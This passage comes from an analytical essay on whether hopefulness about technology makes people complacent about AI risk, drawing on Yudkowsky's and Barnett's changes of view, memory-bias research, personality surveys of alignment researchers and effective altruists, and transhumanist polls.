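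The sudden ending is doubtful too. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky writes that in late 2002 "everything fell into place at once". Yet in 2001 he had already finished *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design for a safe AI. In its abstract, he asks whether an artificial mind would be "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile". A whole book seems like more work than he would have put into a backup plan for an unlikely event. One reader, replying to the 2008 essays, remembered most of the change happening about a year earlier than Yudkowsky said, and feeling intense relief when the book came out.

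Both memories could be accurate. Yudkowsky may have worked on safety throughout 2001 and realised only later that his whole approach was unsafe. A message he wrote on 9 December 2002 doesn't settle the matter. In it, he welcomed research into enhancing human intelligence, but complained that nobody was paying for it and that computers kept getting faster. In 2008, a reader who couldn't tell from the message asked him whether he had written it before or after his realisation.

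Old web pages are less reliable than old emails, because their authors can revise them. Some time after July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note to *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) saying that much of the plan was obsolete and that his new institute did not intend to develop AI by an open-source method. Anyone reading a copy without the note would misjudge what he believed that autumn. *The Singularitarian Principles* is dated 1 January 2000, but he revised it in April 2001. The available copy of *Creating Friendly AI* is a reissue under the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the institute adopted only in 2013, so someone could have reworded the abstract after 2001. The 2008 essays have changed too. In the current edition, the Yudkowsky of 2001 promises that "MIRI" will start coding as soon as it has enough money, although the institute did not yet have that name.

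The early writings also don't show whether hope kept Yudkowsky from seeing the danger sooner. In August 1999 another list member, Eugene Leitl, wrote that a singularity might be "too interesting for monkeys to survive", meaning humans. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Singularity?*, answered "Untrue". He wrote that, given some open-source AI code and a nanotechnology laboratory with a poorly secured internet connection, it would all be over before anyone had time to panic. Today he might use the same sentence to describe how everyone dies. The reply looks like complacency, but a gloomy person who believed that superintelligence must be moral could also have written it.

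Yudkowsky certainly knew that wishes can mislead. In his September 1998 post *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he urged readers to tear their eyes away from their yearnings and wrote that a dream can be broken "by the death of hope, or by a greater dream". This makes it more believable that he had recently blamed his own attachment to nanotechnology. But he ends the post by looking forward to a "Final Dawn", so knowing about wishful thinking does not seem to have made him suspicious of the greater dream.

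People also often use the essays to explain more than they can. In 2004 Yudkowsky still thought humanity's survival required somebody to build a safe superintelligence before somebody else built a dangerous one. In the 2016 interview he imagined a well-paid research project on an island, and doubted that any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long. He later proposed a treaty to halt the work. The 2008 essays describe his change from wanting to build AI quickly to wanting to build it safely, so they cannot explain why he eventually decided that nobody should build it.

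In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) writes that Yudkowsky "dramatically changed his mind" and links his present views to an obsession with death. But Yudkowsky hated death both before and after the change, so that hatred alone cannot explain it. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky recalls that as a young man he thought first of unequal intelligence when he considered life's unfairness, and that by 2008 he thought first of death and old age. This slightly supports Watkins, because Yudkowsky's concern with death may have grown as he became more alarmed. But people also tend to think more about death after concluding that everyone may soon die, so the alarm may have caused the concern.

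### A move towards faster development

Matthew Barnett moved in the other direction. In 2023, while a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, he described one way AI could go wrong and leave people powerless. In 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate as much human work as possible. He now argues openly for speeding AI up.

His stated reasons are that faster AI would bring medical breakthroughs that could save billions of lives, and economic growth that would make people everywhere better off. He thinks a violent takeover by AI is possible but unlikely, and that a pause would not make it much less likely. Even if a pause did help, he would accept the risk for the sake of the lives that faster progress could save. So hope is one of his stated reasons. It is legitimate for him to weigh the benefits he hopes for against the risk if he has estimated the risk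 fairly, but his account cannot show whether hope also lowered that estimate.

When a critic quoted the 2023 comment to him, Barnett agreed that his views had changed on several factual and moral questions, but thought the critic inferred too large a change. He still regarded the scenario as his best guess about how AI might go wrong. He said he had used the word "disempowerment" carelessly, because it covers both a violent seizure of power and a peaceful transfer in which AI systems gain legal rights and people hire them to run things. He said he had always objected to a violent seizure and had far fewer objections to a peaceful transfer.

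The 2023 comment doesn't show whether Barnett had this distinction in mind when he wrote it. He may have had it in mind and expressed himself badly, or he may have drawn it later and then read his old comment in that light. An accelerationist who starts an AI company has a reason to stress that his views have stayed the same, because critics are quick to suspect that he changed them to suit his business. Yudkowsky instead stresses the break with his past, and refers to his younger selves in the third person, as "Eliezer1997" or "Eliezer2001".

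People can also see danger as a reason to move faster without having gone through a conversion. When the young Yudkowsky concluded that nanotechnology might kill everyone, he became more determined to build AI quickly. Someone who knew only that he had become worried in 1998 about extinction would have guessed wrong about how it affected his plans.

### How groups shape the stories

Sociologists of religion have long known that converts' stories are poor guides to why they converted. In *Accounting for Conversion* (1978), James Beckford examined how Jehovah's Witnesses in Britain described joining. They described months of study in which they gradually came to understand the Bible, and seldom mentioned a sudden experience. Their organisation teaches that people find the truth through this kind of study. Other Protestant groups expect a sudden rebirth, and their members tend to report one.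 Beckford argued that converts learn what a proper conversion looks like and describe their own in those terms.

David Snow and Richard Machalek reviewed the research in *The Sociology of Conversion* (1984). They noted that converts give past events new meanings, leave out those that no longer fit, and change their accounts as the group changes. They concluded that researchers should treat these accounts as evidence of what converts believe now, and be very reluctant to use them to explain what caused the conversion. A convert can give such an account with complete sincerity.

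Yudkowsky's essays fit the pattern quite well. He was writing for people who wanted to learn how reasoning goes wrong, and the introduction to the collected series, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, uses his life to illustrate "the dynamics of irrational belief". Nearly every episode ends with a lesson about reasoning. He says his younger self had not yet heard of Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist best known for research on errors of judgement, and he explains that self's mistakes with concepts he learned later. He once told readers to assume that anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier was by a different person with the same name. A rationalist who had become alarmed because his friends were would have found it much harder to turn his story into a lesson.

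But the comparison with religion has limits. The Witnesses joined an organisation that already had a standard story, whereas Yudkowsky launched LessWrong the year after he wrote his. The community may value the discovery of errors partly because its founder had discovered one. We would also expect a true story to match the group's values. Mathematicians give mathematical reasons for abandoning a conjecture, and they are usually right about why they abandoned it.

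### How people misremember what they used to think

Even someone with no audience would have trouble remembering their conversion accurately. In *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973), George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high-school students for their views on about 30 social questions, including whether to bus children to different schools to achieve racial integration. One or two weeks later, students who agreed with each other about busing met in small groups to discuss it. Each group also included a student who worked for the experimenters and had prepared good arguments for the opposite side.

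After hearing the arguments, students who had opposed busing became much less opposed to it, and most of those who had supported it now opposed it. The experimenters then asked them to recall their original answers, and warned that they would check. The former opponents remembered having been much more favourable than they had been, and the former supporters, on average, remembered having opposed busing. Hardly any of them thought the discussion had changed their mind. Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered their answers well, so forgetting alone cannot explain the result.

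Gregory Markus found something similar over a much longer period. *Stability and Change in Political Attitudes* (1986) uses a panel of Americans who were in their last year of high school in 1965, together with their parents. Interviewers questioned them again in 1973 and 1982. In 1982 they gave their current views on issues such as marijuana's legal status and government help for minorities, and tried to recall what they had said nine years earlier. On most of the issues, their memories were closer to their 1982 views than to their actual 1973 answers, which hid how much they had changed.

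Anne Wilson and Michael Ross described a bias that can work the other way, in which people criticize their past selves to feel better about their present ones. *From Chump to Champ* (2001) reports six studies of how people compare the two. In one, students rated their own qualities near the start of a term and again later. Their ratings did not improve, but the students believed they had improved, because they remembered their earlier selves as worse than they had rated them at the time.

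An earlier experiment by Michael Conway and Ross, published in 1984, is even closer to the case of someone who has studied rationality. They randomly assigned students to a study skills course or a waiting list. The course did not improve students' marks, but those who took it later remembered their original skills as worse than they had reported at the time. Students on the waiting list showed no such bias. This suggests that people who expect to have changed may misremember their past in a way that fits that expectation.

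These biases make different errors likely in different people. Someone who has never thought of themselves as a convert will probably underestimate how much their views have changed, like the students in the busing experiment. Someone who has publicly called their past views foolish may exaggerate how foolish they were. Yudkowsky's claim that he once saw no hint of danger in AI, which his own posts contradict, fits the second bias. Barnett's insistence that he had mostly meant the same thing in 2023 fits the first, but it also fits an accurate memory. None of the experiments tested people who had written hundreds of pages about the opinion in question, and such people may remember it better than a teenager remembers a questionnaire answer.

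### When a story deserves weight

Such stories still have some value as evidence. Historians and courts give extra weight to statements that damage the person making them, because people rarely invent those. Yudkowsky admitted that he had spent six years pushing for something that would have killed everyone. He had also given up saying that he was ready to write code, which he believed the public and other AI researchers wanted to hear.

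How damaging an admission is depends on the audience. In 2002, telling donors and researchers that he did not know how to build AI safely would have been damaging. By 2008 he had readers who admired people for admitting mistakes, and one of them remarked that his posts about how stupid he had been were only another way of showing how smart he was. So his change of plans, made when it was damaging, is better evidence of sincerity than the confession he published later.

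Strangers have argued about whether Yudkowsky's alarm was against his interest. Hollerith thought Yudkowsky had simply learned more about AI, and claimed that Peter Thiel, Yudkowsky's biggest early donor, had refused to keep giving except for narrower purposes. Another user replied that predicting doom had brought Yudkowsky more money and admiration for less work, and that he had suffered a breakdown when his sibling died. Neither gave evidence. The death cannot have started the change, because Yudkowsky's brother died in 2004, three years after *Creating Friendly AI*. Hollerith also pointed out that Yudkowsky could not have known pessimism would attract donations, since nobody had yet raised money that way. That is a reasonable argument about his original motives, but not about why he continued.

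A reader who wants to use a conversion story as evidence about hope can follow a few rules:

1. Separate events from causes. "I published a plan in 2000" is something others can check, whereas "I published it because I was too hopeful" is an interpretation, even when the person interprets himself.
2. Look for something the person wrote at the time, preferably an email or post that other people received, and find out whether anyone has edited it since.
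3. Prefer the earliest retelling, and notice what later versions add.
4. Ask what the admission cost the person in front of that audience, at that date.
5. Before reading the old texts, write down what they should contain if hope caused the mistake, and what they should contain if it did not. If both lists are the same, the texts cannot decide the question.

The last rule is the hardest to satisfy, because Yudkowsky's posts from the late 1990s should be enthusiastic about AI and dismissive of warnings whether hope had blinded him or he had merely accepted a bad argument about morality. Posts in which he applied the same argument to a technology he did not care about, and saw its flaw, would favour hope as the cause. A historian would need to search systematically for such posts, and for posts in which he missed the flaw there too.

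Even a perfect set of conversion stories would leave out most people. Suppose that 1,000 hopeful people hear the case for alarm about AI. Fifty of them, or 5 percent, become alarmed, 20 become calmer, and 930 hardly change their views. If ten of the alarmed people and one of the calmer people write about it, ten of the 11 published stories will end in alarm, and a reader may wrongly conclude that hopeful people usually see the danger once someone explains it. The 930 have no conversion to write about. They include people who ignored good evidence because they were hopeful and people who judged, correctly or not, that the evidence was weak.

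Others change without noticing a turning point. One LessWrong user said they found it very hard to tell when and how they had changed their mind about anything. Another user replied with a list of reassuring thoughts about AI that they had given up. They had once believed that giving a machine the right values couldn't be that hard, that society would adapt if progress was slow, and that people could play rival AI systems against each other. They rejected the last belief after reflecting that wars between human factions have not helped chimpanzees play us against each other. The user described no crisis or loss of faith, and gave this account only because someone asked.

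## Temperament and other common causes

A calm person may find it easy to believe that technology will turn out well and hard to feel alarmed about AI, while an anxious person tends toward the opposite. An observer would then see that more hopeful people were less alarmed, even if hope had no effect on their sense of danger. Statisticians call a trait that produces both attitudes a common cause. Anxiety is one candidate, and so is dispositional optimism, the general habit of expecting things to go well. A willingness to take risks or a taste for disagreeing with the crowd might also produce both attitudes.

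### How a trait can imitate the effect of hope

Suppose that in a group of 1,000 people, half are calm and half are anxious. Of the calm people, 80 percent are hopeful about advanced technology and 10 percent are alarmed about AI. Of the anxious people, 20 percent are hopeful and 50 percent are alarmed. Among people of the same temperament, those who are hopeful are as likely to be alarmed as those who aren't.

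| Temperament | Hopeful people | Alarmed among them | Other people | Alarmed among them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Calm | 400 | 40 (10%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Anxious | 100 | 50 (50%) | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 90 (18%) | 500 | 210 (42%) |

In the group as a whole, hopeful people are less than half as likely as the others to be alarmed. A researcher who looked at calm and anxious people separately would find the hopeful ones just as likely as the others to be alarmed.

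This method depends on knowing who is calm. Suppose a questionnaire mislabels a random fifth of the calm half and a random fifth of the anxious half. Among the people it labels calm, 12 percent of the hopeful and 30 percent of the rest are alarmed. Among those it labels anxious, the figures are 30 and 48 percent. The gap is about 18 points in each labeled group, compared with 24 points in the whole group, so about three-quarters of the false effect remains. Some popular questionnaires measure each trait with only two questions, so a study that uses one to control for personality may fail to remove most of personality's influence.

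Some traits could make people both more hopeful and more alarmed. One may be openness, psychologists' term for curiosity and a readiness to entertain new ideas. An open person may take both the promise of immortality and the threat of extinction more seriously than most people do. Hope and alarm would then seem compatible, as the counterexample argument holds, even if hope made each person somewhat complacent. Grace and colleagues concluded that AI researchers' views were too complex to fit on a single line from optimism to pessimism, as we would expect if some people more readily believe in extreme outcomes of either kind.

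The effect of contrarianism is harder to predict, because it depends on whom the contrarian wants to disagree with. In 1995, it could have led someone to hope for superhuman machines if they wanted to disagree with most people, or to fear them if they wanted to disagree with the Extropians.

### Personality tests of effective altruists and alignment researchers

In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company, surveyed about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers (who try to make AI systems do what their designers intend). It recruited them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and offered to donate $40 for each eligible response. The survey included a test of the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (the tendency to feel anxious and upset).

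According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, effective altruists and alignment researchers both scored higher than the general population on every trait except agreeableness, where only the effective altruists scored higher. The largest difference was in neuroticism. Fewer than 15 percent of either group had a strong taste for risk. AE Studio suggested that sensitivity to negative emotion and an aversion to risk might help attract people to these groups, which would make temperament a common cause of the kind in the table.

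The 2018 survey of effective altruists suggests the opposite. About 1,500 respondents took an optional ten-question Big Five test, and the researchers compared them with other people of the same sex and similar age. Male effective altruists scored lower on neuroticism than other men. For men in their twenties and thirties, the difference was nearly 0.4 standard deviations, which is small to medium by the usual conventions.

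The two surveys probably disagree partly because they used different samples to represent the general population. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) say that they took their population scores directly from the paper that validated their questionnaire. For that paper, *Evaluating the complete (44-item), short (20-item) and ultra-short (10-item) versions*, Mastrascusa, Antunes and colleagues (2023) tested 3,565 Brazilian adults recruited through social media and universities in late 2020, during the pandemic. More than 70 percent were women.

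Among AE Studio's alignment researchers, men outnumbered women by about nine to one. Women score higher on neuroticism on average, so comparing this mostly male group with mostly female Brazilians should have made the researchers look calmer than a comparison with other men would. They still scored higher on neuroticism, which supports the result. But people from different countries may interpret the questions differently, and we can't tell from the published figures which way that would bias the comparison. Mastrascusa and colleagues describe answers running from 1 to 5 but print population scores that start at 0, so the two sets of scores may not be on the same scale.

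The surveys were also six years apart and used different questions. AE Studio accepted only effective altruists who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause, but this rule does not seem to explain the disagreement. The 250 or so respondents to the 2018 survey who volunteered for more than five hours a week still scored lower on neuroticism than AE Studio's sample. The 2018 comparison is better because it matches people by age and sex. There is therefore no good evidence that effective altruists are unusually anxious. The case that alignment researchers are unusually anxious depends on the comparison with Brazil.

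The 2018 data also allow a more direct test of whether anxious people favour work on distant catastrophes. The researchers compared how much priority respondents gave to AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and other existential risks with how much they gave to poverty and mental health. After they controlled for age and sex, neuroticism did not reliably predict which causes respondents favoured. The clearest link was that people less inclined to see things from others' perspective were slightly more likely to prioritise existential risks. The respondents had all chosen the same movement, which limits how much they could differ, but a strong effect of anxiety should still have been visible among so many people.

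Dispositional optimism does not seem to keep people from spending their careers on the danger of AI either. About 18 percent of the alignment researchers, or roughly 22 people, said they led or helped to lead an organisation. Among these leaders, AE Studio found a group of extremely optimistic people, who agreed with statements about life in general, such as "I see myself as someone who is an optimist". However, starting an organisation may itself require optimism.

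One reader who had abandoned the questionnaire halfway doubted that many senior people would have finished it, and expected these "leaders" to run small or informal groups. AE Studio replied that about 80 percent of the alignment researchers who responded had funding for their work and about 75 percent had done it for more than a year. That makes them genuine researchers, but they may still differ from those who ignored the survey.

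No published study appears to have given accelerationists and risk advocates the same personality test. AE Studio had no accelerationist group in its data, so its figures cannot show whether people in e/acc are calmer, more optimistic or fonder of risk than alignment researchers. Anyone who calls one camp neurotic or the other reckless is relying on impressions, mostly of a few famous people.

### Personality and attitudes to AI among the public

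Studies of the general public can at least show whether the traits are related to attitudes towards AI. In *The mediating role of positive orientation in the relationship between personality traits*, Talik (2026) analysed answers from 922 Polish adults about AI's effect on their lives and work, their future use of it, and its value for humanity. Talik also measured their positive orientation, a combination of optimism, self-esteem and satisfaction with life. People with a more positive orientation liked AI slightly more (a correlation of 0.15), and people higher in neuroticism liked it slightly less (−0.11).

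Talik's figures allow a rough test of the common-cause explanation. If neuroticism were the only reason that a positive orientation goes with liking AI, the correlation between those two should equal the product of their separate correlations with neuroticism:

(−0.43) × (−0.11) ≈ 0.05

The actual correlation is three times the expected one. Talik measured neuroticism with only two questions, so the expected figure probably understates its influence. The lowest reliability he gives for any trait on the Polish test is 0.45, and dividing by that figure raises the expected correlation to just over 0.10. Even on this generous assumption, anxiety explains only about two-thirds of the link. The rest could come from another trait or from hope itself.

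When Talik included positive orientation in the analysis, the apparent effect of neuroticism on attitudes to AI fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. He concluded that calmer people like AI more because they have a more positive outlook in general. If he is right, hope, or something close to it, affects people's attitudes to AI. But he measured everything at the same time, so he could not show that the outlook came first. Optimism and low anxiety also overlap so much that the questionnaires may partly be measuring one disposition twice. Before the analysis, he removed 102 people with outlying answers, who may have included some of those with the strongest views.

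Results from other countries are mixed. *GAAIS-J*, a Japanese study, reports that neuroticism went with less positive and more negative attitudes to AI (correlations of −0.17 and 0.14). *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education* links neuroticism among Chinese students to worry about data privacy and security. But in *The relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality*, a study of 253 students in China, the more neurotic students had weaker negative attitudes (−0.26). Openness in that study went with both stronger positive attitudes (0.37) and stronger negative ones (0.25), which would make hope and alarm look compatible.

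Truity's *How your personality shapes your attitude toward AI* reports that, in over 56,000 survey responses, neurotic people were more pessimistic about AI and open people more sceptical. The article says personality "strongly" predicts attitudes but gives no effect sizes, and Truity's business is personality tests. The lead researcher, Cameron Berg, also co-wrote the AE Studio report, so the two sources are not fully independent.

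Few of these questions concern extinction. Someone could expect AI to be useful at work, good for humanity on balance, and 10 percent likely to kill everyone. Guingrich and Graziano's study of Americans, *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, came closer to the subject. Most participants disagreed with statements of doom. Participants tended to view AI's large-scale impact more favourably if they were less neurotic, less lonely, more agreeable or more at ease with technology.

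If neuroticism is as weakly linked to attitudes to AI as most of these studies suggest, it could explain only a little of the distance between the camps. If risk advocates scored one standard deviation higher on neuroticism than accelerationists, a correlation of 0.15 would mean that their average attitude to AI differed by only 0.15 standard deviations. Small shifts do matter more for rare opinions. If 1 percent of people hold some extreme view of AI, a shift of that size would raise the figure to about 1.5 percent. But it would be too small to explain the difference between a typical accelerationist and someone like Yudkowsky.

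### Expecting every kind of disaster

Some people may simply give high probabilities to disasters of every kind. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) examined forecasts by specialists in catastrophic risks and by superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Respondents who thought a catastrophe from AI was more likely also thought catastrophes from engineered diseases and nuclear weapons were more likely. Some of this correlation is reasonable, since better AI could help someone make a bioweapon.

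That explanation does not work for another catastrophe in the data that seems unrelated to AI. The third of respondents most worried about AI gave this catastrophe a 0.14 percent chance by 2100, and the least worried third gave it 0.01 percent. This fourteenfold difference is some of the best evidence that a general disposition affects people's estimates of danger. It is weaker evidence that this disposition also determines how much they hope for, because someone can expect many disasters and still think a wonderful future is attainable.

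Clancy thinks the specialists are more likely to be biased, because people who are too pessimistic may choose to study catastrophes, and their work seldom shows them that they were wrong. He could see no reason why people who are too optimistic would do well in forecasting tournaments, but one possible reason is that most tournament questions are about the next year or two. Dramatic changes usually don't happen that soon, so a person who habitually expects nothing dramatic will score well. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes a further problem on the forecasting site Metaculus, where users can safely predict survival because lost points won't matter if everyone dies.

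People's habits with numbers can also affect their p(doom). Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplies the probabilities of six premises, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. He warns that readers may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, which would lower the result. Someone who gives each premise 90 percent ends up with 53 percent, while someone who gives each 80 percent, perhaps only because they dislike sounding certain, ends up with 26. *The Economics of p(doom)* points out that a person with no idea, who answers 50 percent to each of four basic questions about AI, ends up near 20 percent. So does someone who is sure that transformative AI is coming but thinks people have a fair chance of controlling it.

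### Whether the work changes the person

Years of thinking about human extinction might make anyone anxious, so alignment researchers' anxiety may be a result of their alarm and not its cause. If so, comparing equally anxious people would be a mistake. Suppose alarm makes people anxious and hope calms them. An alarmed person who is only as anxious as an unalarmed colleague probably has more hope to offset the alarm. Comparing the two would make hope and alarm seem to go together, much as tainted food seemed to protect the feverish party guests from flu, and could hide a real tendency towards complacency.

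Personality is stable enough to make temperament a plausible cause, but not stable enough to rule out the reverse. In 2000 the psychologists Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 studies that tested the same people repeatedly. Over about seven years, the correlation between a person's earlier and later scores was 0.54 for college-age people and 0.64 for people around 30. With a correlation of 0.6, about 70 percent of the more anxious half of a group would still be in that half at the end of the period. Most alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey were under 30, when scores still change a good deal. In 2017 Roberts and other colleagues reviewed 207 studies of therapy and similar interventions and found that personality scores changed noticeably within months. Emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, changed most. If treatment can make people calmer, a frightening job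 might make them less calm, though none of those studies tested this.

The 2018 survey report calls it unlikely that effective altruism had much effect on how anxious people say they are, partly because male members reported below-average anxiety. But anxious people may also have left. One participant in the discussion compared the movement to air traffic control, a job that could make its workers anxious while putting off people who were already anxious. A panel study that included people who quit could distinguish these possibilities.

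The anonymous answers to AE Studio's survey are public, so someone could start by checking whether newcomers to alignment research are as anxious as veterans. If they are, the work probably hasn't made the veterans much more anxious, unless the anxious ones tend to leave the field.

### Political outlook

A libertarian may be hopeful about technology because free markets produce it, and slow to accept a danger that would justify government control. Someone who trusts governments might be more willing to believe in dangers that call for regulation. Politics could therefore lead the same people to be both hopeful and calm, even if hope had no effect on calm.

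An experiment on climate change shows that people's politics can influence their beliefs about danger in this way. In 2014 the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay told Americans about predicted warming and a policy to deal with it. When the policy was government regulation, 22 percent of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise as much as predicted. When it relied on the free market, 55 percent did. The evidence for warming was the same in both cases, so the Republicans' dislike of regulation had affected their belief in the predicted warming. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on e/acc supporters and the risk from AI.

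The Independent reported that for some people e/acc is simply about opposing burdensome regulation and the "doomers" who want sharp limits on AI. On the other side, about 55 percent of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed, and 80 percent of the effective altruists, called themselves progressive to some extent. Only four of the alignment researchers and two of the effective altruists were conservatives. These figures are consistent with a political divide between the camps, but the survey included no accelerationists, so it can't measure how large the divide is. Surveys of transhumanists have also found a range of political views.

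AE Studio found that politics matters even among people who study the danger of AI. More than 60 percent of the alignment researchers in its sample supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI. Berg and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each researcher's position from personality and moral values. To predict support for a pause, the model relied most on how much the researcher valued liberty, which includes resistance to government control. This ranking does not give the size or direction of the effect, and it may not hold in another sample because this one had only about 125 people. Still, valuing liberty could easily lead a worried researcher to oppose a pause.

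### Money, careers and friends

A financial stake could also make someone praise AI and play down its dangers. The founder of an AI company needs investors and customers to believe in its future, whatever the founder privately hopes. Verdon and Andreessen both have money at stake in AI, so it is hard to tell how much of their confidence comes from hope.

But some people with enormous stakes in AI have given high estimates of the danger. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, Altman, Amodei and Musk have each mentioned figures of roughly 10 to 25 percent in interviews, and in early 2025 all three were still developing AI at full speed. Their interests evidently didn't keep them from calling AI dangerous, but may have affected what they were willing to do about it.

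Risk advocates have interests too. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in The Batch, the newsletter of the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that people have incentives for doomsaying. This is plausible, since an institute devoted to preventing extinction would struggle to raise money if its staff decided that extinction was very unlikely. But DeepLearning.AI also has an interest, because it benefits from enthusiasm about AI.

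Safety researchers in Field's survey were more concerned about catastrophic risks than people in industry, but it is unclear whether the job or the opinion came first. Comparing people's risk estimates before and after they change employers would help answer this, especially if they moved for a reason unrelated to their views, such as a partner's career.

Friends may influence people as much as money does. Carlsmith writes that the people he talks to most about AI risk, who are also his friends and colleagues, are "heavily selected for being concerned". He expects this to distort his judgement in ways that are hard to correct. By May 2022 his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 had risen above 10 percent, and he may not know how much of the rise came from his friends. Someone whose friends all work at AI start-ups probably has a similar problem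 in the other direction, and may pick up their hopes along with their estimates of the risk.

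## Surveys of transhumanists

From about 2003, some of the thousands of members of transhumanist organisations filled in questionnaires about what they wanted and expected. Their answers are the best evidence about ordinary members, but most came from self-selected respondents, and very few of the published questions mention danger.

### What members wanted

The World Transhumanist Association ran the first large surveys under James Hughes, by then its executive director. Hughes (2007), in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue*, reports more than 1,100 responses from members to two surveys, which he dates there to 2004 and 2005. (Elsewhere he dates the first to 2003.) One aim was to find ten questions that people could use to tell whether they were transhumanists. These are six of them, shortened, with the 2005 results:

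| Question | Yes |
|---|---:|
| Do people have a right to extend their capacities with technology? | 95% |
| Does being open to new technology work better than trying to ban it? | 94% |
| Would it be good if people could become many times more intelligent? | 92% |
| Would it be good if people could live for hundreds of years? | 80% |
| Would you consider uploading your mind to a computer if you could not stay conscious otherwise? | 78% |
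| Should parents be able to have children by cloning, once it is safe? | 76% |

With this much agreement, a researcher would have trouble finding members with little hope to compare with the rest. But Hughes picked these questions because members agreed on them, so members presumably disagreed more on his other questions. The questions he picked also cover only half of hope, since someone can think a life of several centuries would be good but still doubt that anyone will ever have one.

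The survey questions often exclude danger through their wording. A member who thought cloning extremely risky could still accept it "once the technology is safe", and a later survey included a question about rights for robots that "aren't a threat to human beings". Hughes classed the question about bans as a measure of technological optimism, but someone who fears technology and thinks bans never work would also answer yes.

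A smaller study did include risk in its questions. For *The Transhuman Heresy*, Bainbridge (2005) collected 435 questionnaires, first at a transhumanist conference in 2003 and then in classes at religious colleges and a secular university. Respondents judged stories about people trying radical technologies, such as a brain surgeon having his mind scanned by a process that would destroy his brain. Bainbridge randomly varied the details, such as whether the person choosing cryonics was a scientist with an incurable disease or a healthy teacher who just wanted to see the future. These changes made very little difference to whether respondents thought the plan was good.

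If a strong reason to hope makes people more willing to accept a risk, respondents should have judged the dying scientist's plan more favorably than the teacher's. But they were judging someone else's risk, and more than half had no doubt that God exists, so the result is weak evidence of how transhumanists weigh their own hopes.

### The "cataclysmic" question

The association surveyed its approximately 5,000 members again in 2007 and released the results on 15 January 2008. Almost a third of respondents predicted that emerging technologies would cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds (2008) responded the next day in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, a post on a blog critical of human genetic engineering. He italicised "cataclysmic" and concluded that a large minority of members seemed happy to promote technologies they expected to have dramatic, widespread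 and negative results.

If Reynolds was right, a third of the respondents expected a disaster within 33 years and supported the technology anyway, which would make them reckless rather than complacent in belief. But "cataclysmic" can also describe a violent change that people welcome, and Hughes, who ran the survey, has used it that way. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes (2012) describes early socialist futurists who believed a "worldwide cataclysmic revolution" would end capitalism and speed up science and medicine.

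Members with very different expectations could agree with the statement. One might think machines will kill everyone in 2035, another that a benevolent superintelligence will abolish ageing and money that same year, and a third that a decade of riots over lost jobs will be followed by plenty for all. The statement also doesn't mention AI, so a fourth member could agree because of engineered viruses.

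Reynolds also noted that only 46 percent of respondents believed humans and posthumans could coexist in one society and polity. He took this to mean that most foresaw serious conflict between enhanced and ordinary people. Some probably did, but others may have been unsure, or may have expected posthumans to leave for space or everyone to become posthuman.

### The Terasem survey

In July 2012 the writer Hank Pellissier ran a 49-question survey for Terasem Movement Inc., an organisation that promotes storing people's minds as digital files. In *Transhumanists*, Pellissier (2012) reports 818 responses in nine days. Two well-known futurists had told their contacts about the survey, more than 20,000 people if their lists didn't overlap, and *h+ Magazine* made it a feature article. The editor of another futurist site, KurzweilAI, declined to post the link, partly because she doubted the survey's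 method. The respondents were self-described transhumanists. About 90 percent were male and 55 percent were under 30.

These respondents were hopeful by almost any standard. Radical life extension was a top ambition for 80 percent of them, and 76 percent wanted immortality. Pellissier also asked what they predicted for the next 50 to 100 years:

| Prediction | Share |
|---|---:|
| Accelerating progress, then a singularity | 56.5% |
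| Slow human progress | 25.8% |
| Expansion through the solar system in 100 years | 13.3% |
| Human extinction in 100 years | 2.8% |
| Expansion through the galaxy in 50 years | 1.0% |
| Human extinction in 50 years | 0.9% |

Only 3.7 percent, or about 30 people, predicted extinction. This is weak evidence of complacency, because the shares add up to 100, so respondents apparently chose a single prediction each. If every respondent had put the chance of a singularity at 50 percent, slow progress at 30 and extinction at 20, nobody would have chosen extinction. The first option also doesn't specify what follows the singularity, so someone who expected it to end in extinction could have chosen either answer.

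The way software displays results can mislead just as badly. In 2009 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank Hughes helped to found, polled its readers about popular futurist predictions. In *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions*, Treder (2009) announced that only 6 percent believed a singularity was certain before the middle of the century, and praised their scepticism. A reader then pointed out that each percentage was a statement's share of all the agreement in the poll. If every respondent had agreed with every statement in a ten-statement poll, each statement would have scored 10 percent. Treder apologised and withdrew the claim.

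### The 2013 survey of IEET's audience

More than 400 people answered a longer questionnaire from IEET in 2013. About half called themselves technoprogressives, the name Hughes's wing of the movement had adopted. Hope varied more in this survey than in the association's. Among the technoprogressives, 88 percent thought it would be good if people could live in good health for hundreds of years, compared with 62 percent of everyone else. Roughly a quarter of the sample, perhaps 100 people, did not agree. That is enough for a rough comparison between more and less hopeful respondents, but IEET does not seem to have published one.

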